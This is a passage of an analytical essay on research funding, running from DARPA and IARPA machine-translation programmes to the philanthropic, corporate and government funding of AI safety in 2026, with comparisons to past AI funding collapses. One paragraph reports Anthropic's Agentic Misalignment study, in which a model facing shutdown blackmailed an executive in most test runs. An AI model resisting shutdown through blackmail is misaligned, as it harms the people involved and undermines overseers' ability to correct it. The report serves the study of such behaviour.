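DARPA launched the next programme, BOLT, in October 2011. Earlier programmes had mostly used news and broadcasts, and systems trained on them did badly on informal writing. BOLT kept Chinese and Arabic but moved to discussion forums, text messages and chat, and focused on Egyptian Arabic. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *BOLT* describes how the consortium collected and translated this material for the teams. DARPA could move researchers to a new problem by changing the test data, without asking them to change languages or methods.

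Rare languages needed a bigger change. DARPA's *LORELEI* estimated that the existing approach cost tens of millions of dollars and took several years per language, mostly to produce translated or transcribed text. The LORELEI programme began around 2015 and aimed to give useful help within 24 hours of an emergency in a place whose language no system covered. DARPA had tried something similar in 2003 by having researchers build a Hindi system at short notice.

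LORELEI's main goal was to build software that could pick out topics, names, places and events, rather than to translate. DARPA argued that even perfect translation would leave analysts with more text than they could use, and ALPAC had made a very similar argument in 1966. According to DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2017), the programme cost $22.2 million in 2016 and $25.9 million in 2017, and DARPA requested $31.6 million for 2018. By then the old translation budget had been renamed and also covered other kinds of AI, including $23.8 million requested for systems that could explain their conclusions.

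The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran two related programmes. Babel, from 2011, funded research on searching recorded speech for keywords, and MATERIAL, from 2017, funded research on finding foreign documents with English queries and summarizing them in English. According to Rubino's *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages*, Babel's manager wanted languages with a variety of sounds, grammars and writing systems, but also considered how many people spoke each language, how good the telephone lines were and whether the region was safe enough for collecting recordings. She preferred languages that nobody on the research teams spoke.

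Babel and MATERIAL both barred teams from paying for language expertise, to make them rely on machine learning. Teams developed their methods on practice languages, then received a "surprise language" for the official test. In MATERIAL's first phase they practised on Swahili and Tagalog and were tested on Somali. This made it hard to succeed by tuning a system to one language, which GALE's design had allowed. By the end of Babel, Rubino writes, teams could build a useful keyword search for a new language in a week.

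IARPA also opened a Swahili contest to anyone. Slator's *Found in Swahili* reports 37 registrations, including teams from India, China and Russia. Even a sponsor with secret purposes could get researchers in rival countries to work on its problem by offering data and a score.

### Companies take the lead

In 2005 Franz Och, who had moved to Google, showed a research workshop that translation kept improving as Google trained its system on more text, up to more than a trillion words. One of Saphra's co-authors was there and remembers people's alarm. Each equal gain in BLEU required doubling the text. Google used over a thousand processor cores, which no university group could match, and some researchers feared that their grant applications and dissertations had become pointless.

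Google released its new system to the public in 2006, at first only for translation between Arabic and English. Its reasons for starting there aren't documented, but DARPA had spent years paying for Arabic data and tests, so the system may have been most ready in that language pair. Google's later choices followed its own market. Intelligence agencies mostly want to read foreign documents in English, but a company selling products abroad also needs translation out of English, which the American programmes had mostly neglected.

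Commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English for several years. University groups pooled their resources and wrote free software, and in 2013 one of them won with modest hardware. Saphra and colleagues credit cheaper computers and KenLM, a program that stored very large language models efficiently. They conclude that gaps in computing power are temporary and that researchers should not abandon a subject because companies are ahead in it.

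The next change partly supports them. Neural networks, which learn to translate whole sentences without a table of phrases, overtook the older statistical methods within about two years, and much of the early work came from universities. Military money also played some part, since an influential 2014 paper came from BBN, a BOLT contractor. Google switched to neural translation in 2016. Saphra and colleagues note that its old system had remained a phrase table to the end, and that the many attempts to add grammar and meaning to such systems had produced no lasting inventions. Researchers had not been able to tell in advance, from either test scores or funding, which unfashionable idea would win.

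Their optimism fits the years since 2016 less well. University groups caught up in 2013 because computers became cheaper faster than Google's needs grew. But Saphra and colleagues report that the computing used for the largest models has been doubling in under a year, much faster than hardware improves. By 2024, a general-purpose model from Anthropic was winning most of the language pairs at the Conference on Machine Translation, the field's main annual competition and the successor to the workshop where Och had spoken.

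Government agencies lost influence for a related reason. When DARPA paid for most of the research, it could move the field by changing a test, but once companies were spending far more than any grant, they had less need to care about its tests. In 2017 the annual Jelinek speech and language workshop ran without government money for the first time, with companies paying for all of it. Companies also tend to favour work that leads to products, which leaves less room for speculative research. DARPA and IARPA kept the most influence over work that companies had little commercial reason to do, such as systems for Somali.

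### How researchers score translations now

By 2025 BLEU was no longer the main evidence that one good system was better than another, though many papers still reported it. Researchers more often use metrics such as COMET and MetricX, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. These can score "reduced" as a good substitute for "cut". Many researchers also ask a large language model to find and grade the errors. Both methods can share the weaknesses of the systems they evaluate, so for its official rankings the Conference on Machine Translation still has people mark the errors in a translation and judge how serious each one is.

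Human judgement also has problems. Saphra and colleagues describe competitions in which people's preferences between pairs of translations did not produce a consistent ranking. Untrained raters recruited online agreed with experts less than some automatic metrics did. People also tend to reward fluent text even when it is less accurate. Saphra and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether people can do a particular job with the output, as DARPA did with novice translators until 1994.

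Professional translators don't agree on a single standard either. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, interviewed 19 of them. Those who worked on legal and medical documents cared most about consistency and literal accuracy. One who worked in advertising and news thought a text about meditation "has to be meditative". Those translating software had to make sure the words fitted on the screen.

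## How is safety-relevant AI research paid for today?

By the 2010s companies were paying for most research on machine translation, and safety-relevant AI research now depends mainly on private money too. AI companies employ their own safety teams, and philanthropic funders planned to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, several times what the known government programmes cost. Civilian agencies in Britain and the United States pay for testing and some academic research. Defence agencies have recently begun asking universities to study some of the same problems for military reasons.

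### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives far more to AI safety research than any other charitable funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes recruiting and training people. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

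Coefficient gives two main reasons for the increase. Its staff think that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors, and want organisations to be large enough by then to use the money well. Coefficient does not name these donors, but people who own shares in AI companies seem the most likely.

Coefficient mostly looks for projects itself instead of waiting for applications, and it encourages groups it already supports to ask for more. Its main limit is staff time. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. This speed helps new groups start while the problem is still open,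 but it leaves much to the judgement of a few people.

Three recent awards total almost $300 million. Resolution, a new research organisation, received $160 million. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million of this depends on hiring targets and the organisation's need for computing power. Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, received more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, received $68 million over three years. So the $1 billion is what Coefficient promises in 2026, and groups will spend much of it later.

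Other funders have different priorities. Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, publishes a research agenda for academics. Its 2026 call, summarised in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, invites research on why models still learn goals that fail under pressure or in unfamiliar conditions despite companies' safety work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). His priorities include legal limits on AI, such as off-switches and certification for data centres.

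The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, puts the main funders side by side:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M |
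| SFF | Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | The Schmidts | $10M | $20M |
| Five smaller funds | Various | Under $20M | $30–45M |
| **Total** | | **About $550M** | **About $1,800M** |

Several of these numbers are rough. The bulletin estimated Longview's 2026 figure by doubling what Longview moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess based on $130 million of announced grants, and the programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Some money appears twice, because large funders give to small ones. Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funds, started in 2026 with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others.

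The totals also depend on what counts as safety. For 2025, Coefficient's own figure is $351 million, while the bulletin counted about $400 million in public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, says in its notice *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* that Coefficient's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year. All three figures can be right, but someone who wants to know how much went to technical research should probably start from the smallest.

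Funding for AI safety has grown, however it is defined. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement, who include most of the early funders, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

Small grants still help people get started. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four people who give out money on its platform made the first grant, of $143,000 in August 2023, to Timaeus, a group that applies pure mathematics to how neural networks learn. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, and Manifund calculates that its own "stake" has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than it has spent on all such grants. This calculation treats a later grant as if it were a share price, but that grant is only weak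 evidence about the research, though it is good evidence that a bigger funder liked the team.

### When FTX collapsed

Philanthropic money for AI safety has already disappeared suddenly once. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. In November FTX could not repay its customers. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

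People who had turned down other work because of FTX grants had to find new support quickly. FTX's creditors could also ask groups that had already received their money to return it. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several organisations that recruit people into AI safety, later agreed to repay about $26.8 million. The bankruptcy lawyers also demanded records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million.

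Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply for funding. But it paused most new commitments in these fields for a while, because less money was available and it expected to be choosier. This also affected people who had never dealt with FTX. Nobody seems to have published a count of the projects that closed, so the lasting damage is hard to judge. The field as a whole recovered, probably because a funder with more money than the Future Fund remained.

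### The companies' own teams

AI companies may well spend more on safety research than philanthropists, but they don't publish figures that would settle it. Any figure would also be hard to interpret, because a company could count some work as either safety or product development. For example, teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Company executives decide how much to spend on safety research and can change their minds. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

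Companies can offer safety researchers daily access to the newest models and their training records, which outside funders can't. The case against relying on companies comes partly from former employees. Resolution's chief, Geoffrey Irving, led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He and his co-founders believe that safety research at the companies has narrowed to "too few total bets", most of them purely experimental, and that urgent work on current models draws people away from anything more speculative. Resolution wants to combine experiments with mathematical theory, hoping to know before training a superintelligent system that it will be safe. The founders also stayed outside the companies because they "might need to yell" if they found only obstacles. They were raising money and recruiting when they wrote this, so they had a reason to stress what the companies neglect. Still,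 a company's safety staff would clearly find it harder than outsiders would to announce that the company's main plan won't work.

The companies also pay for some outside research. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million, with donors including Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. The companies put money into government programmes too, and the British government has made the most use of this.

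### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (roughly $85 million) and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release and studies how to keep AI systems under control. It couldn't do much of its testing without the early access that AI companies give it to their models.

The institute began as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name on 14 February 2025. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that it would work with the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and set up a team on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Ministers said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its research changed less than the new name suggested, and it still lists alignment (making AI systems behave as intended),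 control and the risk of systems acting on their own among its research areas.

The institute's grants changed somewhat more. Before it was renamed, it planned grants for protecting society as a whole, and UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 recipients of up to £200,000 each. After the renaming, the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, also with grants of up to £200,000, and presented it as strengthening the country's defences against misuse and the failure of critical systems. But later in 2025 the institute launched its largest grant programme, for alignment.

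The Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project*). Its sixteen funders include the British, Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, or a fifth of the total (Capacity, *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, 2026). The Canadian contribution supports four projects, each with up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026).

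In February 2026, UK AISI expected to award a second round of grants that year, and its *Our priority research areas* said that applications should reopen in the summer. The institute later changed this to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it planned other academic grants. It hasn't said why, but the likely reason is that people who ran the programme left. Irving, the institute's chief scientist, started Resolution with two colleagues from its alignment team and recruited more of the team.

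Resolution will have a large office in Berkeley, California. Its grant from Coefficient is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. The researchers are still working on alignment, and may get more done with more money. But the British government has lost people who could judge alignment research on its behalf, and academics have lost a round of grants that some were probably preparing to apply for. Resolution's founders also admit that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may make the shortage worse for others. They don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring.

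The institute isn't short of money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promises it another £120 million over an unspecified number of years. The same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, plus up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value. They are useful only while the companies keep offering them, and they tie the laboratory's work to those companies' products.

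### ARIA stops a competition

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that lets individual programme directors take large risks. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists an £18 million competition within the programme for a single team to lead the machine learning work.

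ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how this competition ended. Programme director David Dalrymple told two colleagues shortly before applications closed that he would probably choose no winner. Ordinary commercial models had improved so fast that he expected many of the abilities he wanted to fund to arrive anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

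Anyone preparing a bid lost that work and the chance of winning. But if Dalrymple was right about the likely result, stopping early saved bidders some time and spared ARIA a poor investment. The decision also shows that private-sector progress can make a public research plan obsolete within a year or two of its design.

ARIA kept the programme but changed its purpose to developing software for proving that other software does what it should, with cybersecurity as the first use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that existing contracts for these tools continued unchanged. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a £20 million call open in late 2026. Teams can get £2.5–3.5 million each to build security products, which AI will help to verify and another team will try to break into. They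 can apply at any time, and a quarterly deadline fell on 31 October.

### The American centre

The US government's AI testing body has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, which had scored DARPA's translation tests. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March, Wired reported that new instructions for the institute's outside research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

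ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of NIST has been standing in since July. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress asked why.

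Control of the US government's AI testing centre has moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials around April to help manage the centre. Three of the centre's senior staff were to move to the White House and report to them. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that some critics worry the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The public evidence doesn't show why the centre's reports stopped, but a testing body that keeps its results private can't do much to influence outside researchers.

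The centre is still working. In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, the first test it had made with the centre. The government chose the subject, chemistry, and the test has 600 questions about procedures that could be useful or harmful. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about two thirds. Models that recognised a question as possibly dangerous usually answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale says it keeps the questions private so that nobody can train a model on them. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much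 AI adds to what a person could do alone.

Congress could write the centre into law, which would make it harder for a future Commerce Secretary to abolish it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would do this and authorise money for the centre. The bill wouldn't guarantee the money, because Congress decides each year how much to spend.

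### The National Science Foundation and DARPA

The NSF used to have a programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, specifically for the safety of AI systems that learn from data. Open Philanthropy partly funded it. Its last deadline was in January 2024, and its web page is now archived. The NSF's main new effort in this area is AI Forge, which it runs with DARPA.

AI Forge began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told DARPA to lead a programme with the NSF and the testing centre. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and a group of defence officials, which helped set the research questions. The resulting report by DARPA (2026) openly aims to do more than meet military needs, arguing that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" towards abilities that national security also requires.

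The programme covers interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability means making a model's behaviour understandable to people. NSF describes control as producing strong evidence that a model stays within limits today and preparing for more capable models. Robustness here means withstanding deliberate attacks. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) lists 15 research challenges and awards of $750,000 to $3 million. The June announcement asked universities how they would take part, so the programme had barely started.

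Philanthropists also fund these subjects, and an academic who studies control might apply to Coefficient or to AI Forge with much the same idea, but different people set the questions at each. Defence officials care most about attacks and about systems that soldiers can rely on, and the companies at the workshop had good reason to favour problems that were useful to them. Neither group had much reason to ask whether anyone should build the most dangerous systems.

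Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total U.S. federal spending on science is set to fall in 2027, even as the government promises more money for using AI in research. AI safety research will have to compete with other sciences for this smaller budget.

### How much depends on AI companies?

Funding for safety-relevant AI research in 2026, excluding the companies' own teams, is roughly $2 billion. This estimate could easily be off by several hundred million dollars, because it mixes promises with spending and includes policy work, training and biosecurity. Most of the money comes from a few donors. Coefficient accounts for about 56 percent of the philanthropic forecast, down from almost three quarters in 2025. If it halved its giving, the other philanthropic funders would have to increase their combined giving by about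 64 percent to make up the difference. The British institute's annual budget is about a twentieth of the philanthropic total.

Many of these donors also have money in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, announced in May 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI. Funders with one of these connections account for nearly four fifths of the money expected in 2026. How much each still holds isn't public. Moskovitz and Tallinn made their first fortunes elsewhere, though Moskovitz's came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is now spending heavily on AI.

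Having several funders therefore protects research less than it seems to. The research group FAR.AI received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the group's main supporters. The people behind all three funders invested in Anthropic.

So far these shares have mostly made donors richer. FTX put $500 million into Anthropic, and the managers of its bankruptcy sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors. Coefficient's plans for a wave of new donors also make most sense if AI companies remain valuable.

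In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI is adding to the risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud computing companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. In its Financial Stability Report the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread. It also thought that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

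If those profits don't arrive, safety research could lose several sources of money at once. Companies might cut their own safety teams, donors would have less to give, and OpenAI and Anthropic might give fewer credits to government laboratories. In 2022 Open Philanthropy could help because its money didn't come from cryptocurrency. A fall in AI shares would probably hurt most of the large funders together, including the one people would turn to for help.

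The damage would depend on how far prices fell and how quickly. Donors who have sold some of their shares or set money aside could keep their promises for years. Redwood's grant covers two years and Epoch's three, so both groups would have some time to adjust. A bad year in the stock market would affect a junior researcher on a one-year fellowship long before it affected Resolution.

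## How far does the comparison with machine translation hold?

The history of MT is a better guide to the future of safety research than to the future of AI as a whole. Governments don't pay for most commercial AI, so no government committee could do to it what ALPAC's report did to MT. But a few people could still take away most of the money for safety research outside AI companies.

### The likenesses

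The Air Force supplied nearly half of the federal money for MT up to 1965, and Coefficient Giving expects to supply more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026. In both fields, several research groups could close at once if one funder changed its mind. Sponsors with practical needs also choose many of the research questions. The Air Force wanted Russian papers translated into English, and defence officials helped set the questions for AI Forge.

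Safety researchers have also made forecasts with deadlines. OpenAI gave its superalignment team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI, then dissolved it after ten months. The field also depends on a forecast about danger, because Coefficient's staff think AI may soon transform society. If the next few years pass quietly, some donors will probably conclude that the danger was exaggerated, even if the research was good.

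Safety researchers also use demonstrations on chosen cases. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 leading models in charge of an invented company's email. In one scenario, the model could read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and knew of no such case in real use.

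This resembles the Georgetown demonstration of 1954, but it was meant to support a different kind of claim. Leon Dostert wanted people to believe that his method would work on Russian in general, which 61 prepared sentences couldn't show. One case was enough for Anthropic, because it wanted to show that a model could behave this way at all. The 96 percent figure is still no guide to how often models do this in ordinary use, though newspaper readers may easily take it for one.

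Finally, funders will have to judge the research they paid for. Coefficient will have to decide by about 2029 whether to renew its grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI. A funder who applied ALPAC's practical test and wanted visible results within three years would reject some of the more theoretical safety work.

### The differences

Today's AI systems work, whereas the MT systems of 1966 mostly didn't. Senator (2026) compares the present boom with an earlier one in *Implications for AI Research* and cites a survey in which 78 percent of organisations used AI for at least one task. Researchers who study models already in daily use don't have to persuade a sponsor that the technology will exist.

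Private money also far exceeds public money. Senator puts corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. Philanthropists plan to give about $1.8 billion to safety in 2026, less than 1 percent of that. Unlike most MT researchers in 1966, a safety researcher who loses a grant may be able to get a job at an AI company. But the company will decide what they work on, so this protects researchers better than it protects their choice of questions.

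MT had a clearer test than most safety research, because someone needed to read a Russian document and the translation either helped or didn't. Safety research often succeeds by preventing accidents. If a company fixes a dangerous fault before release, nobody can point to the accident that it prevented, and a sceptical funder may ask whether the accident was ever likely. This is a serious difference, but MT's test was not entirely clear either, since ALPAC's assessment depended on whether 175 people really read each translation in full. Some safety research also has an obvious user, such as a company that wants to know whether its model will help someone to make a weapon.

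Safety research could also lose its funding for reasons that have little to do with broken promises. Funders might come to see the danger as remote, or prefer another goal. American computer science offers a precedent, because Congress restricted defence research funding in 1969 out of worry about the military, not because the research had failed. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment amid public anger over the military's influence on universities. The amendment allowed the Defense Department to pay only for research with "direct and apparent" military use, and some of the department's basic computing programmes moved to the NSF.

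### Lighthill and British AI

Other parts of AI also lost their funding, and those cases help to show whether MT was typical. The closest parallel is the report that Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, wrote in 1972 for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. The council, which published the report in 1973, had been receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted the opinion of someone outside the field.

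The *Lighthill Report* (1973) sorted AI research into three kinds. Lighthill gave qualified approval to practical automation and to the use of computers in studying the brain, but he thought the work meant to connect them, mainly on robots and general problem solving, had largely failed. One reason was the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the pieces grows so quickly that a faster computer hardly helps.

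Lighthill also thought researchers had promised too much. He wrote that MT had produced the "most notorious disappointments", and his evidence was ALPAC's 1966 review in the United States. So ALPAC's verdict on MT became an argument against AI in another country. He added that nothing since had shaken the verdict, although the US Air Force had by then been using Systran for about two years.

Lighthill's review was much smaller than ALPAC's. He charged for 39 days' work, at a total cost of £491.40, according to *What is science for* (Agar, 2020), a study based on Lighthill's papers. Agar also shows that the council had steered this apparently independent report at the start. Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh University, complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions, and questioned why he had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its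 robots.

The council's motives are not entirely clear. Bushell (2025), an archivist at the Royal Society, mentions in *Brain boxes* the council's worry about undelivered results and suggests that it was also concerned about the cost of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex wanted. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, writes that the council acted because it had heard about quarrels among Edinburgh's senior staff. Howe later ran the department, so he knew about the quarrels at first hand. All three concerns could have mattered.

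Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. That number probably makes the loss look worse than it was, because Michie had a separate unit by then, another founder had moved to Sussex, and two researchers left in 1979 for Edinburgh's own computer science department.

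The people who stayed did important work, some of which indirectly helped bring the money back after the cuts. Geoffrey Hinton, later a leading figure in neural networks, finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1977. The department also produced a version of the programming language Prolog, which strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. That project alarmed the British government into starting the Alvey programme in 1983.

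Alvey was worth £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government. It covered several kinds of computing, and AI went under the name "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", which Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) describes as a deliberately coined synonym. Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, shows that the government had allocated £133 million to 192 projects by July of that year. Edinburgh's AI department grew from four academic staff to 15.

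Lighthill's effect in the United States is disputed. In *A Brief History of AI*, Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) give a common account that the ALPAC and Lighthill reports halted American and British support for AI. They wrongly say that both reports were aimed mainly at neural networks. ALPAC wrote about translation, and Lighthill included neural network models among the brain studies he thought worthwhile.

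The National Research Council's history describes a milder effect in the United States. The Defense Department did set up a panel after Lighthill's report, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. But the main AI centres, at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, kept nearly all their DARPA funding, though they had to show more practical results. Saul Amarel, an American AI researcher, said of the report that "it didn't affect this country". The same criticism could therefore end most research in a field that depended on one council, but only redirect research in a larger field.

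### DARPA's speech programme

Lawrence Roberts started DARPA's speech understanding project in 1971 against the advice of another committee under John Pierce. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a limited subject, spoken by a few people in a quiet room. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for five more.

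Carnegie Mellon's system, HARPY, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and people disagreed about how DARPA had run them. Some of the agency's managers thought the programme had failed, and DARPA did not fund its second five years. J. C. R. Licklider, who had advised on the goals, said the programme had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it".

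In 1972 Lighthill called large spending on the recognition of ordinary speech "wholly wasted". DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984, this time with agreed tests, after an eight-year gap that was much shorter than MT's. One reason may be that companies kept the work going. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical method within DARPA's earlier programme, went to IBM in 1975 and later founded Dragon Systems, which built Lingstat.

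### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. Digital Equipment used one called R1 to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. Toosi and colleagues credit it with $40 million in revenue in about four years. By 1985, companies were investing about $1 billion a year in expert systems, and new firms sold software for building them and special computers to run them.

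Senator describes what went wrong. The programs became unreliable at the edges of what their rules covered, they couldn't learn, and their rules were expensive to keep up to date. They often handled only a small part of someone's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's day, so a program that diagnosed well saved little time. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations became good enough to replace the special computers at a much lower price.

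Expert systems survived after investors lost interest in them. Senator notes that database companies built rule processing into their products, and the National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use. The technology had worked, but not well enough to justify what investors had paid. People who think AI is safe from a bust because it works also need to show that it will earn enough. The current figure of $252 billion is more than 80 times the 1985 figure, even after inflation.

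A crash in the market and a crash in research funding can come years apart. Public research money did not fall when the market did. Federal spending on AI research, including DARPA's Strategic Computing program, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. But DARPA's spending on basic AI research dropped from $44 million to $36 million in 1988, and more cuts followed in the 1990s.

| Field | Money involved | Who stopped paying | The complaint | What happened next |
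|---|---|---|---|---|
| American MT | $4.1 million in fiscal 1964 | Federal agencies | Poor translations at a high price | DARPA started a new programme in 1991 |
| British AI | Research council grants | Science Research Council | Unmet promises, perhaps also costs and quarrels | Alvey brought new money in 1983 |
| DARPA speech | $3 million a year from 1971 | DARPA | Disputed tests | DARPA returned in 1984 |
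| Expert systems | About $1 billion in 1985 | Companies and investors | Unreliable outside narrow limits, costly to maintain | Other software absorbed the methods |

Like MT, every other field in the table had raised high expectations. But a field could lose its funding without breaking its promises, as the speech programme arguably did. The length of the funding gap seems to have depended more on whether someone else was willing to pay. We can't tell from these cases how likely a bust is, because historians write more often about fields that collapsed than about fields that overpromised and kept their grants.

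### A collapse of what?

"Another AI winter" could mean at least three things:

| What changes | An example |
|---|---|
| Money for AI in general falls | Expert systems in the late 1980s |
| Money for safety falls while other AI money doesn't | The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| Money moves between safety and other goals | OpenAI dissolving its superalignment team in 2024 |

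Some people concerned about safety would welcome less funding for building more powerful systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity focused on risks from technology, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and called for public funding for safety research. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and argue for an international ban.

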